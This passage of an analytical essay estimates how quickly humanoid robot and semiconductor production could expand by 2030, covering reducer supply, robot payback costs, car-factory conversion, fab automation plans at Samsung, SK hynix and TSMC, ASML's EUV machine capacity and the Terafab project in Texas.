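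Taking factories and parts together, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer production expands aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would take unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands.

### The growth needed by 2030

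The table starts from 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and shows how fast production would have to double to reach various levels by 2030.

| Humanoids made in 2030 | Where the number comes from | Increase on 2026 | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Forecast by Smart Analytics Global | 10 times | 14 months |
| 800,000 | One doubling a year | 16 times | 12 months |
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable after a jump in demand, according to Denain and Rivière | 30–60 times | 8–10 months |
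| 5–10 million | Plausible after a jump in demand, according to Denain and Rivière | 100–200 times | 6–7 months |
| 1 billion | Conversion of the world's car factories | 20,000 times | Just over 3 months |

Output in 2030 depends heavily on the starting point. From 20,000 robots a year, closer to the 2025 level, annual doubling would give only 320,000 in 2030, and reaching 5 million would take a doubling every six months. From 50,000, four more years at 2026's growth rate would almost reach 5 million. Industries rarely grow that fast once they are large, but forecasters have recently been too cautious about this one. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese humanoid sales of around 28,000 in 2026. Chinese makers had almost certainly passed that by September.

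The Denain and Rivière figures are also annual rates reached only at the end of 2030, so fewer robots would be at work by then than one might assume. If production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year three years later, factories would make about 7.5 million humanoids over that period. Binder expects robot production to grow to tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI. That would be hard to reach before 2031 unless AGI arrives very soon or most of the robots are simpler than humanoids.

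The scenario requires robots that can do most manual work by the end of 2027, but success rates in 2026 were well short of that. If demand for robots jumped a year later, construction would take up much of 2029, leaving only about a year of full production.

### What a robot costs and earns

Robots should become cheaper as factories make more of them. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000, when makers produced perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar energy. After ten doublings, makers would produce about 10 million robots a year, at roughly $11,000 each.

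The result depends heavily on the assumed 20% price reduction per doubling. Todd notes that the reduction has ranged from 5% to 40% in other industries. Ten doublings would bring the price down to about $60,000 at 5% and about $600 at 40%. Some humanoids are already much cheaper than his starting price. Unitree sells its G1 for around $13,500, but it is the size of a child, and a machine that could lift heavy parts all day would cost more. Four-legged robots offer a better precedent, since Chinese makers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%.

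A robot could be worth buying long before its price fell to $11,000. Binder imagines one that costs $30,000 and does the work of a person who costs $30 an hour. It would pay for itself after 1,000 hours of work, or about six weeks if it never stopped.

No robot works like that yet. The next table keeps Binder's price and wage but changes how much the robot works, how fast it is and what it costs to run. Todd assumes that repairs cost a third of the purchase price each year, or $10,000 here, and that running the AI could initially cost as much as $10 an hour. He based the AI figure on the price of an older OpenAI model and expects that cost to become negligible within six years. Electricity adds only about three cents an hour.

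| How the robot works | Net saving per year | Time to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| All the time, at human speed, with no running costs | $262,800 | 6 weeks |
| 60% of the time, at half human speed, with repairs | About $69,000 | 5 months |
| The same, with AI at $10 an hour | About $16,000 | 22 months |
| 1,000 hours a year, at 40% of human speed, with repairs | $2,000 | 15 years |

The last row uses the speed and hours of the humanoids in the Chinese bearing plant. It may assume too many repairs, because a robot that is idle for most of the year should need fewer. But even with no repairs, the robot would take two and a half years to pay for itself, and many buyers would rather wait for a better model. The second row shows that a robot that was slow and often out of action could still pay for itself within half a year, as long as it didn't need constant help. If robots reach that level,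 demand could rise very quickly.

How long the robots would last is mostly guesswork. Todd assumes three years of continuous work but gives no measurements from robots in use. A shorter life would raise the cost per hour and limit how many robots could work at once. Factories that made 3 million robots a year could keep 9 million in use if each lasted three years, but only 3 million if each lasted one year.

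### Converting car factories

Humanoids and cars contain similar parts, including motors, batteries, electronics and sensors, so some forecasters expect the car industry to provide most of the factories. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, told Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that he thinks a company with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all thinking) would buy car factories or partner with their owners. The company would convert the factories to make humanoids, as well as robots for factories, mines and building sites. At first it would also hire millions of people and direct them by phone. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to learn to control robots very quickly, but thinks manufacturing enough robots will be more of a bottleneck.

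Todd estimates how many robots the car industry could make from the weight of the cars it produces. Ninety million cars a year at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg. If converted factories could produce half that weight in 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks the factories might reach that rate in under five years, though he says it could also take much longer.

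Weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make, because a stamping press for car doors cannot cut precision gears. A billion humanoids a year would need about 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now. Assembly plants also rely on several tiers of suppliers, often spread across a region. A commenter on Todd's essay called these suppliers the real bottleneck and argued that robots are much harder to build than electric cars. Their joints need fine tolerances, and each finished machine needs calibration. The commenter thought scaling up would take 20 years and said such machines were still made by hand in laboratories. AgiBot's 20,000 robots suggest that this last point is out of date, at least for simpler humanoids.

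Wartime growth would not be fast enough either. The United States increased tank production about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War. At that rate, humanoid production would take six to seven years to rise from 50,000 to a billion. At the rate for fighter planes, it would take almost ten. Lee said in his conversation with Cotra that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Annual doubling would give a similar range.

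Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, and some forecasters expect a billion robots a year within about a year of its arrival. To reach that rate from the 2026 level in a year, production would have to double every 25 days. Better planning could avoid many mistakes and get more out of existing machines. But a factory that took six months to build would make nothing for half of that year, and suppliers would need new machinery of their own. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* argues that the whole economy likewise produces too little machinery and raw metal to switch immediately to its fastest growth.

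A less ambitious conversion is much more plausible. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months, and Denain and Rivière think American car plants could switch to making robots in 6 to 10 months. This would save Western firms more than a year compared with building new plants, but would save Chinese firms little time.

Parts could still give China the advantage. An executive at a Shenzhen robot company said the company bought over 90% of the key parts for its humanoids within China, according to Sputnik's *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments as Supply Chains Drive* (2026). This is one company's claim, repeated by Chinese and Russian state media, but it fits Denain and Rivière's account. Chinese part suppliers, robot makers and customers often work in the same industrial districts, so they can test and change designs faster than the established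 Japanese gearbox makers. An American carmaker could convert its assembly lines within a year and still have to wait for gearboxes from Asia.

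## Running a chip factory without people

Robots and the AI that directs them need chips, so an industry that expanded without human workers would eventually have to run its chip factories without people too. Machines already do nearly all the routine work in the newest factories, but a large site still employs thousands of people, most of whom look after the machines.

### From wafer to chip

A leading fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across, and makes dozens or hundreds of chips on it at once. A machine first deposits a thin film on the wafer. Another adds a light-sensitive coating, and a lithography machine projects part of the circuit pattern onto it. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. A liquid then washes away part of the coating, and plasma etches the exposed film.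 Other machines strip off the rest of the coating, clean the wafer and measure the result.

The fab repeats this cycle many times, first to make the transistors and then to build layers of metal wiring above them. Some cycles add steps such as polishing the surface flat or implanting atoms that change how the silicon conducts. An advanced wafer goes through a thousand or more steps over about three months and spends much of that time waiting for a free machine.

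Machines then test each chip electrically, cut up the wafer, seal the good chips in protective packages with connections to the outside, and run a final test. An AI processor usually shares its package with stacks of fast memory, which makes packaging demanding too.

### Why tiny error rates matter

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a chip has the same chance of surviving each of 1,000 independent steps, the yield is that chance raised to the 1,000th power.

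| Chance of surviving one step | Yield after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 1 chip in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99% |

If making a chip took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% success rate, almost two-thirds of the chips would be ruined. Real steps are harder to manage because they affect one another. A slight misalignment in one layer may do no harm until a later layer has to connect to it.

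Large chips are also more vulnerable. If fatal specks fall at random, averaging one per 10 square centimetres, about 90% of one-square-centimetre chips will have none. Only 45% of eight-square-centimetre chips will have none, and a large AI processor is about that size. Designers save some damaged chips by switching off the faulty sections.

A maintenance mistake can cost far more than a single bad chip, since a badly fitted seal may spoil every wafer that passes through the machine. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists revenue of $122 billion and shipments of 15 million wafers, or about $8,000 in revenue per wafer. If a machine treated 100 wafers an hour and nobody noticed the fault for a day, 2,400 wafers worth nearly $20 million would be at risk. Fabs measure samples during production to catch such faults sooner, but a fab manager would still want much stronger proof that a repair robot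 is reliable than a laundry owner would.

### What people still do in an automated fab

Small vehicles carry wafers in sealed boxes along ceiling rails. Software routes each box to its next machine, which loads the wafers and follows a stored recipe of temperatures, gas flows and timings while sensors check for drift. TSMC's *Intelligent Operations* describes a transport system that connects several of the company's largest fabs. TSMC also uses AI to schedule production, inspect wafers for defects, detect failing equipment and estimate some measurements from sensor data.

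In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products with 305 process technologies. Such variety usually makes automation hard, but in a fab every product travels in the same boxes and enters the same kinds of machine. The products differ in their recipes and in the masks that carry their circuit patterns.

People still unpack goods and move materials between floors in chip factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*. In older fabs, they also push wafer boxes around on carts. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which make nearly all the world's main computer memory, want mobile robots from different makers to share charging stations so that they can automate old buildings without installing rails. The project is at an early stage, and talks on common robot standards about ten years ago made little progress. Older fabs matter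 for robot production because they make many of the simpler chips that control motors and manage power.

Maintenance takes far more skill. Plasma wears away the parts around the wafer and leaves residue on the chamber walls. Technicians regularly have to stop the machine, open and clean it, replace the worn parts, pump the air out again and run test wafers before production resumes. Engineers diagnose unexpected problems, such as one etching machine producing slightly more defects than its neighbours, and adjust the process for new products. Specialist crews, many of them from the equipment makers, install new machines.

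Intel expects to employ 3,000 people to run the two fabs it is building in Ohio. About 70% would be technicians, 25% engineers and 5% support staff, a company representative told the Dayton Daily News. The site is still under construction, so these figures are hiring plans.

Engineers make up a larger share of the industry as a whole. Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, put scientists and engineers at 39% of American fabrication staff. Most of the rest are technicians and operators without a four-year degree.

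These figures give a rough limit on how much of a fab's work AI could do without robots. Engineers who analyse defects or adjust recipes work mainly with data, so AI could in principle do that work remotely. But if AI replaced every engineer and support worker at Intel's Ohio site, 2,100 technicians would remain. Better diagnosis might reduce that number, but a person or a robot would still have to open the machines.

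### What companies mean by "autonomous"

Samsung (2026) announced in March that it would turn all its factories, including those that make phones and appliances as well as chips, into "AI-driven factories" by 2030. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, would manage quality, production and logistics, while robots would operate lines, move materials and assemble products. The announcement sets no date for removing the last workers. *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*, an article in Tom's Hardware, goes further, relaying a Korean report that the company wants fabs with no human labour by that year.

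Samsung's work on maintenance robots has barely started. The company set up a permanent team for fab robots on 1 September 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects preventive maintenance to be the team's first target. In September Samsung was still working out where robots would travel, where they would work and how to store spare parts. Part locations and maintenance procedures differ between machines, so Samsung has to standardise the work before robots can do it.

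Machines can already do some of this work. In 2024 the equipment maker Lam Research launched Dextro, a robot that installs, fastens and cleans replaceable parts in chipmaking machines. It does a few repetitive jobs very precisely. An industry source told Korea JoongAng Daily that fabs should be easier to automate than the places where general-purpose humanoids work, because fabs have fixed routes and equipment.

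Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, has more confidence in general-purpose humanoids. In *Physical AI robots will automate ‘large sections’ of factory work* (Nolan, 2025), he predicts that they will take over large sections of factory work within five to ten years, because they need only new instructions to do a different job. He was talking about factories in general. In a fab, specialised robots look better for frequent maintenance, since a company can test one procedure thousands of times. They would help much less with breakdowns that nobody has seen before, which are a large part of why fabs need people at night.

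SK hynix, a South Korean company that makes much of the memory for AI processors, plans an "autonomous fab" by 2030. In Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026), its head of digital transformation, Doh Seung-yong, describes software that uses engineers' expertise to help with decisions, AI for the overhead vehicles, mobile robots, and a digital twin, which is a virtual copy of the fab for testing changes without stopping production. *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin* (Buntz, 2026) reports that SK Telecom, a sister company, had put SK hynix's fabs into such a twin by June, with commercial use to follow in stages. Doh spoke of extending automation into areas that still depend heavily on people, which is a weaker aim than running the fab without them.

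Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026) says that TSMC and Intel are also aiming for autonomous fabs by 2030. TSMC's annual report describes its programme more modestly, saying the core objective is to empower employees, partly through wearable devices that let remote teams work together and robots that make staff more productive.

In these plans, "autonomous" mostly means that software schedules production, detects faults and adjusts machines. The newest fabs could plausibly do all of this by 2030 while still employing hundreds of technicians. That would come close to the milestone of a workerless chip factory, which allows for human technicians. A fab that also repaired itself by then would require much faster progress than Samsung's robot team has made so far.

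### Results so far

Samsung reports its most impressive results from packaging. On the lines it has converted to run without operators, production staff fell by about 85%, breakdowns fell by nearly 90% and overall efficiency more than doubled, according to Clubic. These are company figures for a fraction of its packaging lines. Samsung may well have started with the lines that were easiest to convert, and newer equipment could explain some of the drop in breakdowns. Packaging also has fewer steps than making wafers, so the same methods might save less labour in a fab.

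Samsung used to keep even simple error codes inside the plant for security reasons, so a supplier had to send a technician to find out what was wrong. In June it opened a data-sharing platform to more than 60 equipment suppliers, who can now diagnose faults remotely. Someone still has to come to replace a broken part, but they can know in advance which part to bring.

SK hynix says AI has cut the time it spends on tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than 50%. The reported figure has no baseline or comparison group, and its effect on output depends on which tasks became faster. If a machine is down 10% of the time, halving the length of every stoppage would let it process about 6% more wafers. If AI halved only the diagnosis time, and diagnosis took two hours of a ten-hour stoppage, the gain would be about 1%. In either case, the fab would produce more only if that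 machine had been limiting production.

A labour dispute at Samsung offers a rough test of how a fab runs when many workers stay away. On 23 April 2026, between 30,000 and 40,000 employees rallied at the company's Pyeongtaek site, according to ITC.ua's *Samsung забастовка 2026* (2026), which says the whole chip division has 77,000 employees. During that night's shift, output of chips made under contract for other companies fell by 58% and memory output by 18%. These figures come from the union, and Samsung would not comment on them, according to Rambler's *Забастовка в Южной Корее ударила по производству чипов Samsung*, which relays a Reuters report. Other shifts may have made up some of the loss.

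Clubic attributes the difference to the memory plants' greater automation. If that is right, an automated fab can run for a night with far fewer people than usual. But a fab could not postpone maintenance for months, as it can for one night. The larger drop also matters for AI, because contract fabs make most AI processors. The dispute shows that losing workers reduces output, but not that replacing them with robots would raise it.

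### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Running a fab depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and seldom write down. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that every employee in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could well need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine. An AI that had learned about chipmaking only from books would be in much the same position as the people left behind.

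Cotra replies that she expects companies to train AI on this work before it is needed, because automating it would be profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Chipmakers have started collecting the information that training would require. SK hynix is turning its engineers' judgement into data for its software. TSMC gives staff simple programming tools so they can turn years of manufacturing experience into standard procedures. Samsung will have to describe maintenance jobs in detail before its robots can do them. But each company guards what it knows, so an AI trained in one company's fabs might struggle in another's. Some skills are also hard to put into data, and TSMC still sends experts to its suppliers' plants to teach statistical process control in person.

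Learning from textbooks and experiments would work best for faults that appear quickly, such as a leak or a misaligned loading arm. Yield problems can take much longer, because a change to an early step may have effects that appear only in the final test. If each trial took three months and trials had to run one after another, an AI could complete only 16 in four years. Engineers shorten the wait by running part of the process, measuring wafers midway and testing several settings at once. AI could choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for wafers to be processed before it could measure the results.

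In practice, AI could work beside the experts for years before they left, recording what they do and asking why. Lee accepts that some AIs might by then have the information the others need. TSMC's first fab in Arizona shows that expertise can move when experienced people are there to pass it on. It began volume production in late 2024, with what the company calls good yield, using a process TSMC already ran in Taiwan. Lee's scenario, in which the experts all vanish at once, is therefore a weak objection to gradual automation. It is a stronger objection to self-sufficient AI, which would have nobody to ask about a problem that never came up in training.

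Collier, the moderator, also pointed out that automating a fab may be very profitable, but fabs depend on thousands of suppliers, many of whom have less reason to pay for automation. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to automate these suppliers too. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, from one very broad set of data, and she thinks robots will learn physical trades in a similar way. Small suppliers would then not have to pay to train their own AI, but general training alone would not teach it the undocumented tricks each supplier relies on.

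### What removing the last workers would gain

Lee asks whether people limit a fab's output at all. If they don't, a chipmaker that removed them would save little more than their wages. Intel's 3,000 Ohio jobs, at the planned average of $135,000, would cost about $405 million a year. The planned investment is $28 billion, according to JobsOhio's *Intel in Ohio*, or $2.8 billion a year if spread over ten years. That is nearly seven times the wage bill, so making 15% more chips in the same plant would be worth roughly as much as eliminating every salary.

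When profits are high, automation can save a company more than wages, because it may also reduce profit-linked bonuses. Samsung's union demanded bonuses worth 15% of operating profit, or about $27 billion. Clubic suggests that automation would also weaken the union's power to stop production, though Samsung's official reasons for automating are efficiency and quality.

SK hynix needs more chips from the fabs it already has, because new ones take a long time to build and bring up to speed. Doh told a conference that demand from AI was growing faster than chipmakers could expand, according to The Korea Times (2026). Cotra expects automation to speed up individual fabs somewhat, but to help more by making new ones easier to open. Collier points out that American plans to bring chipmaking home always run into a shortage of workers with the right training.

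Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but he wonders whether the scarce resource is Taiwanese expertise that is hard to write down. If so, robots that could only do the physical work would not help much. Karsten and Koslosky offer partial support for this, citing a 2023 government survey in which companies said engineers new to the industry typically needed one to two years of extra training.

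Intel cites an industry forecast that American chip companies will add nearly 115,000 jobs by 2030 and that about 67,000 of them (58%) could go unfilled. About 26,000 of the unfilled jobs (39%) are for technicians. Most of the rest are for engineers and computer scientists, and AI could do much of their work without a robot. AI could therefore relieve more than half of the shortage well before any fab runs without people, and it could also help train more technicians.

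New fabs are limited by buildings and scarce machines as well as staffing. Training an engineer takes less time than building a leading fab, so a company can prepare its staff during construction if it knows when the plant will open. Karsten and Koslosky say the long gap between investing in a fab and staffing it makes this hard to plan. At Intel's Ohio site, crews did not install the first major roof truss of the first fab until October 2026.

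## How quickly chip output could be expanded

To make many more chips, a chipmaker has to build fabs and equip them. In the United States this usually takes three to four years from breaking ground to volume production. Leading fabs need EUV machines from ASML. If ASML keeps expanding at the rate it plans for 2027, roughly three times as many will be in use at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2025. That would be very fast growth for such a complicated industry, but much slower than doubling every year.

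### From bare ground to volume production

Builders first put up the shell of the fab and, inside it, a cleanroom with almost dust-free air. *Terafab is bullshit*, by the blogger damnang2, cites figures from Exyte, which has built about 300 fabs. A large fab takes 83,000 tons of steel, 600,000 cubic metres of concrete and 30 to 40 million hours of labour. It holds around 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections to power, gas, coolant and other supplies, so crews have to make roughly 100,000 connections that all work together.

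Such a fab takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to a blog post by damnang2. The post is a weak source for this comparison, but American projects fit the longer figure. TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Texas Instruments broke ground in Sherman, Texas, in 2022 and opened its first fab there in December 2025, though that fab makes less advanced chips (Bach, *Texas Instruments opens first semiconductor factory at massive Sherman site*).

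Building a chip factory takes 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. Concrete hardens equally fast in both places, so most of the gap must come from permits, experience and the number of people working at once. If the job takes 35 million hours of labor, finishing it in 19 months requires about 11,000 full-time workers, and finishing it in 38 months requires about 5,400. AI that helped American builders match Taiwan's pace would save 19 months without speeding up any physical process.

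The next table shows the stages of bringing a fab from construction to full output. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast the times for installation and for reaching volume production at Terafab, a Texas chip project of Elon Musk's companies, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* (2026). The time for yield improvement comes from an engineer who develops AI models at a Samsung fab in the United States.

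| Step | Typical time | What AI could shorten without robots | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and cleanroom | 19 months in Taiwan, 38 in the United States | Design, permit applications, scheduling | Earthworks, steelwork, and concrete that needs about a month to reach full strength |
| Machine orders | One to two years, mostly during construction | Choice of machines, coordination of suppliers | Making and testing the parts |
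| Installation | 6 months for a research fab, 17 for a large one | Order of work, fault-finding | Moving, connecting and calibrating the machines |
| First wafers | About three months | Initial settings | A thousand or more steps in sequence |
| Yield improvement | One to two years for a leading process | Defect analysis, choice of experiments | Running new wafers to test each change |
| Volume production | About six months to reach | Scheduling, staff training | Running in the remaining machines |

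Many of these steps overlap, so adding up their times would overstate the total. Chipmakers order machines long before the buildings for them are ready. Most of the orders ASML took in the last quarter of 2025 were for delivery in 2027, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. Unfinished buildings can also delay deliveries. ASML expected to make most of its 2026 deliveries in the second half of the year, partly because customers were still preparing their cleanrooms.

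A company can avoid some of the wait by building early. Texas Instruments already has most of a second fab in place at Sherman and says it could start production there quickly if demand rose. Since machines make up most of a fab's cost, an empty building is fairly cheap insurance. Governments or AI companies that expected a surge in demand could pay for dozens of these buildings in advance, but they would still need the machines.

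Yield improvement is harder to speed up because engineers have to wait for the finished wafers from each trial. The Samsung engineer adds that simulations can't replace these trials, and that some faults appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. If a fab needed six rounds of trials lasting three months each, and AI cut the number of rounds to three, production would start nine months sooner. Better inspection machines also help. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, describes one with 25 electron beams that can reveal defects up to a month and a half before the final electrical tests do.

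### The supply of EUV machines

Glass absorbs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so an EUV machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses. A powerful laser hits tens of thousands of tin droplets a second, and each droplet gives off a flash of light that the mirrors direct onto the wafer. The laser comes from Trumpf and the mirrors from Carl Zeiss, both German companies. ASML, which makes the machines, has 5,100 suppliers.

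ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to *Financial performance*, from the same annual report. In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for around 65 machines in 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). These targets exclude high-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer detail, of which ASML sold four in 2025.

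The time needed to double EUV capacity is the number of machines in use divided by the number sold each year, assuming that no machines retire. If chipmakers had 300 machines in use at the end of 2025, a round assumption, doubling would take 6.25 years at the 2025 sales rate of 48 a year. At 65 a year it would take 4.6 years, or between 3.8 and 5.4 years for a starting number between 250 and 350. The next table shows how the result changes when sales grow.

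| Machines sold each year from 2026 | When 300 becomes 600 | In use at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 48, as in 2025 | Early 2032 | 540 |
| 65 | Summer 2030 | 625 |
| 65, 85, 110, then no more growth | Spring 2029 | 780 |
| 65, then 30% more each year | Spring 2029 | About 890 |
| 65, 85, then 80% more each year | End of 2028 | About 1,370 |

The last row adds to ASML's planned growth the acceleration in Soviet tank production, the smaller of the two wartime accelerations in Denain and Rivière's study. Even then, the number of machines would double only about every two and a quarter years. If it doubled every year, it would reach 9,600 by the end of 2030.

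Counting machines understates the growth, because newer ones are faster. ASML's current standard model processes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous one, and a model due in early 2027 will process up to 260. Chipmakers can also upgrade machines they already own, which is quicker than waiting for new ones. If the average machine became 30% faster, 890 of them could do nearly four times as much work as the original 300. But newer memory chips need more EUV exposures per wafer, which would use up part of the gain.

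Lithography machines delivered in 2030 would add little to chip output that year. Chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after ASML delivers the lithography machine, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

ASML could probably expand faster than it now plans. The increases planned for 2027 and 2028 fit into its existing buildings and need no new cleanrooms, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of its July call with investors. By October it expected demand to exceed its planned output and was considering a larger increase for 2028. The company has underestimated its growth before. In November 2024 it forecast sales of €44–60 billion for 2030, but it now expects to exceed €44 billion in 2026.

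The mirrors may be harder to expand. An essay on longform.social argues that Zeiss's capacity effectively limits ASML's output, since no other company can supply them. ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025 to help pay for expansion. Money is evidently already going to the supply chain's main bottleneck, and the 30% increases are what ASML expects with that help.

### A Samsung engineer's estimate

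The Samsung engineer has estimated how much AGI would speed up chip production. He assumes AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. Without it, he expects total chip production to grow by 7% a year and production of advanced chips by 14%. With it, he expects total production to grow by 8.4–9.1% a year and advanced chips by 16.8–18.2% over the next two to three years, even if there are also capable humanoid robots. At the top of that range, the world would be making about 11% more advanced chips after three years than without AGI.

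These rates are less exact than they look. He calculated them by multiplying each baseline by 1.2 and 1.3, and he says the 20–30% uplift is ultimately a guess based on his experience and his reading about how long fabs take to expand. He is 70–80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks and much less confident about what AGI could do.

He does expect AI to transform the office side of a fab. Engineers' analysis might go 100 to 1,000 times faster, and AI could ease the shortage of repair staff by training technicians. But ASML would still take four to five months to assemble an EUV machine, or seven to nine including set-up at the customer's fab. New equipment has to run for weeks or months before some of its faults appear. He thinks humanoid robots would add little, because the newest fabs would need them only for maintenance and repair, and operators would test them for months before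 relying on them for that work.

He puts ASML's output of EUV machines at about 65 a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. ASML's reports support the yearly figure. At 65 a quarter, ASML could double a stock of 300 machines in about 14 months, and EUV supply would hardly limit growth.

His baseline may also be too low. If 300 machines were in use at the end of 2025, ASML's plans would increase that number by 22–24% a year through 2028 without any help from AGI, which is already faster than the growth he expects for advanced chips with AGI. Machines in use and chips produced are different measures, but the gap suggests that ordinary demand for AI has already changed the trend he started from. His low uplift estimate is most believable over his period of two to three years, because most of the fabs that will open in that time are already under construction. It is much less useful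 for judging a longer expansion in which AI helps from the start.

The engineer says he would change his mind if AGI helped ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's current plans would get it to 110 a year.

### Whether chips would limit everything else

Slow growth in chip production would matter less if an automated economy needed few chips. A reader of Binder's growth calculations thought that doubling production of leading-edge chips might be the hardest part of doubling all physical capital every year. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment such an economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. The reader doubted that spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder acknowledged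 that he had not investigated chips in detail and that his data might not show a shortage within a larger sector.

Whether chips are scarce depends largely on how much computation it takes to replace a worker. Binder uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a quadrillion calculations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight current AI chips does about 30 times that. Because it can run around the clock, it could replace around 130 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. Musk plans a cluster of 440,000 Nvidia chips by mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). At Binder's rate, the cluster could do the work of about 7 million people, so chips would hardly be scarce.

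But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If AI needed a thousand times more computation than Binder assumes, the same cluster would replace only 7,000 people. Binder accepts that this could slow growth considerably, though he expects running costs to keep falling. The first AI able to handle unfamiliar physical work may well be expensive to run, as GPT-6 Astra was in the robot trials. Chips would then be scarcest at the start, when industry would most need them in order to expand.

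Enormous spending would help because it could pay for empty fabs, second production lines at suppliers and larger stocks of parts. It does less in the short run, because ASML can't sell more machines than it can make. If one rich buyer gets its machines early, other chipmakers probably have to wait longer.

Fabs can make a robot's simpler chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML can build about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026, twice its capacity for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and plans to expand both at the same rate. Chinese companies, which cannot buy EUV machines, make fairly advanced processors by printing overlapping patterns with DUV, though this takes more steps and tends to lower yield. Older fabs could therefore supply most of a robot's electronics, but they would be much less useful for making the large AI processors that direct the robots.

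New lithography methods could remove ASML's bottleneck, but past development has been slow. ASML worked for almost ten years on its high-NA machines, which still use EUV light, and TSMC doesn't plan to use them until 2030 or 2031. Musk has praised free-electron lasers, which produce light from fast-moving electrons, as a replacement for the tin droplets. Chipmakers would have to test the new equipment at length and might need different masks and light-sensitive coatings. The start-up Substrate, which is developing X-ray lithography, is looking for a site for its first fab, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Texas A&M breaks ground on $226M semiconductor R&D facility*. AI could shorten the design work on any of these methods, but there would still be very little time to build the machines in large numbers by 2030.

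Getting more from each chip is the most promising reply, because software and chip designs can improve before new fabs are built. If production of advanced chips grew by 18% a year, the top of the engineer's range, and each chip did 40% more useful work than one made the year before, the computing power produced each year would double about every 17 months. More efficient AI could also help immediately by running on chips already in use. These gains could give robots much more intelligence, but building more robots would still require more motor controllers and sensors.

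### Terafab

Terafab will test how far money and urgency can shorten these times. Tesla and SpaceX plan to make and package processors and memory on one site in Grimes County, Texas, for robots, driverless taxis and data centres in space. SpaceX announced the site in early August 2026, and drone footage from mid-September showed workers laying foundations. Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects, counts the $16.8 billion first phase as having started in October, according to the Hungarian news site Origo. Photographs in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы*, published on 30 November, show buildings going up. Work continues despite local opposition over tax breaks, water and power.

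Musk told investors on 20 October that Terafab aimed to make a working test chip in May or June 2027 and to reach volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He put "big error bars" on the dates, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. Even the fourth quarter of 2028 would be little more than two years after the first foundations were laid. TSMC took about three and a half years to reach the same stage in Arizona, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. At that pace, Terafab would reach volume production in spring 2030.

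SemiAnalysis comes to almost the same date, with volume production starting around mid-2030. It expects construction to take 20 months, installation 17, and reaching volume another six. Terafab has saved some time by ordering equipment in April 2026, months before it announced the site.

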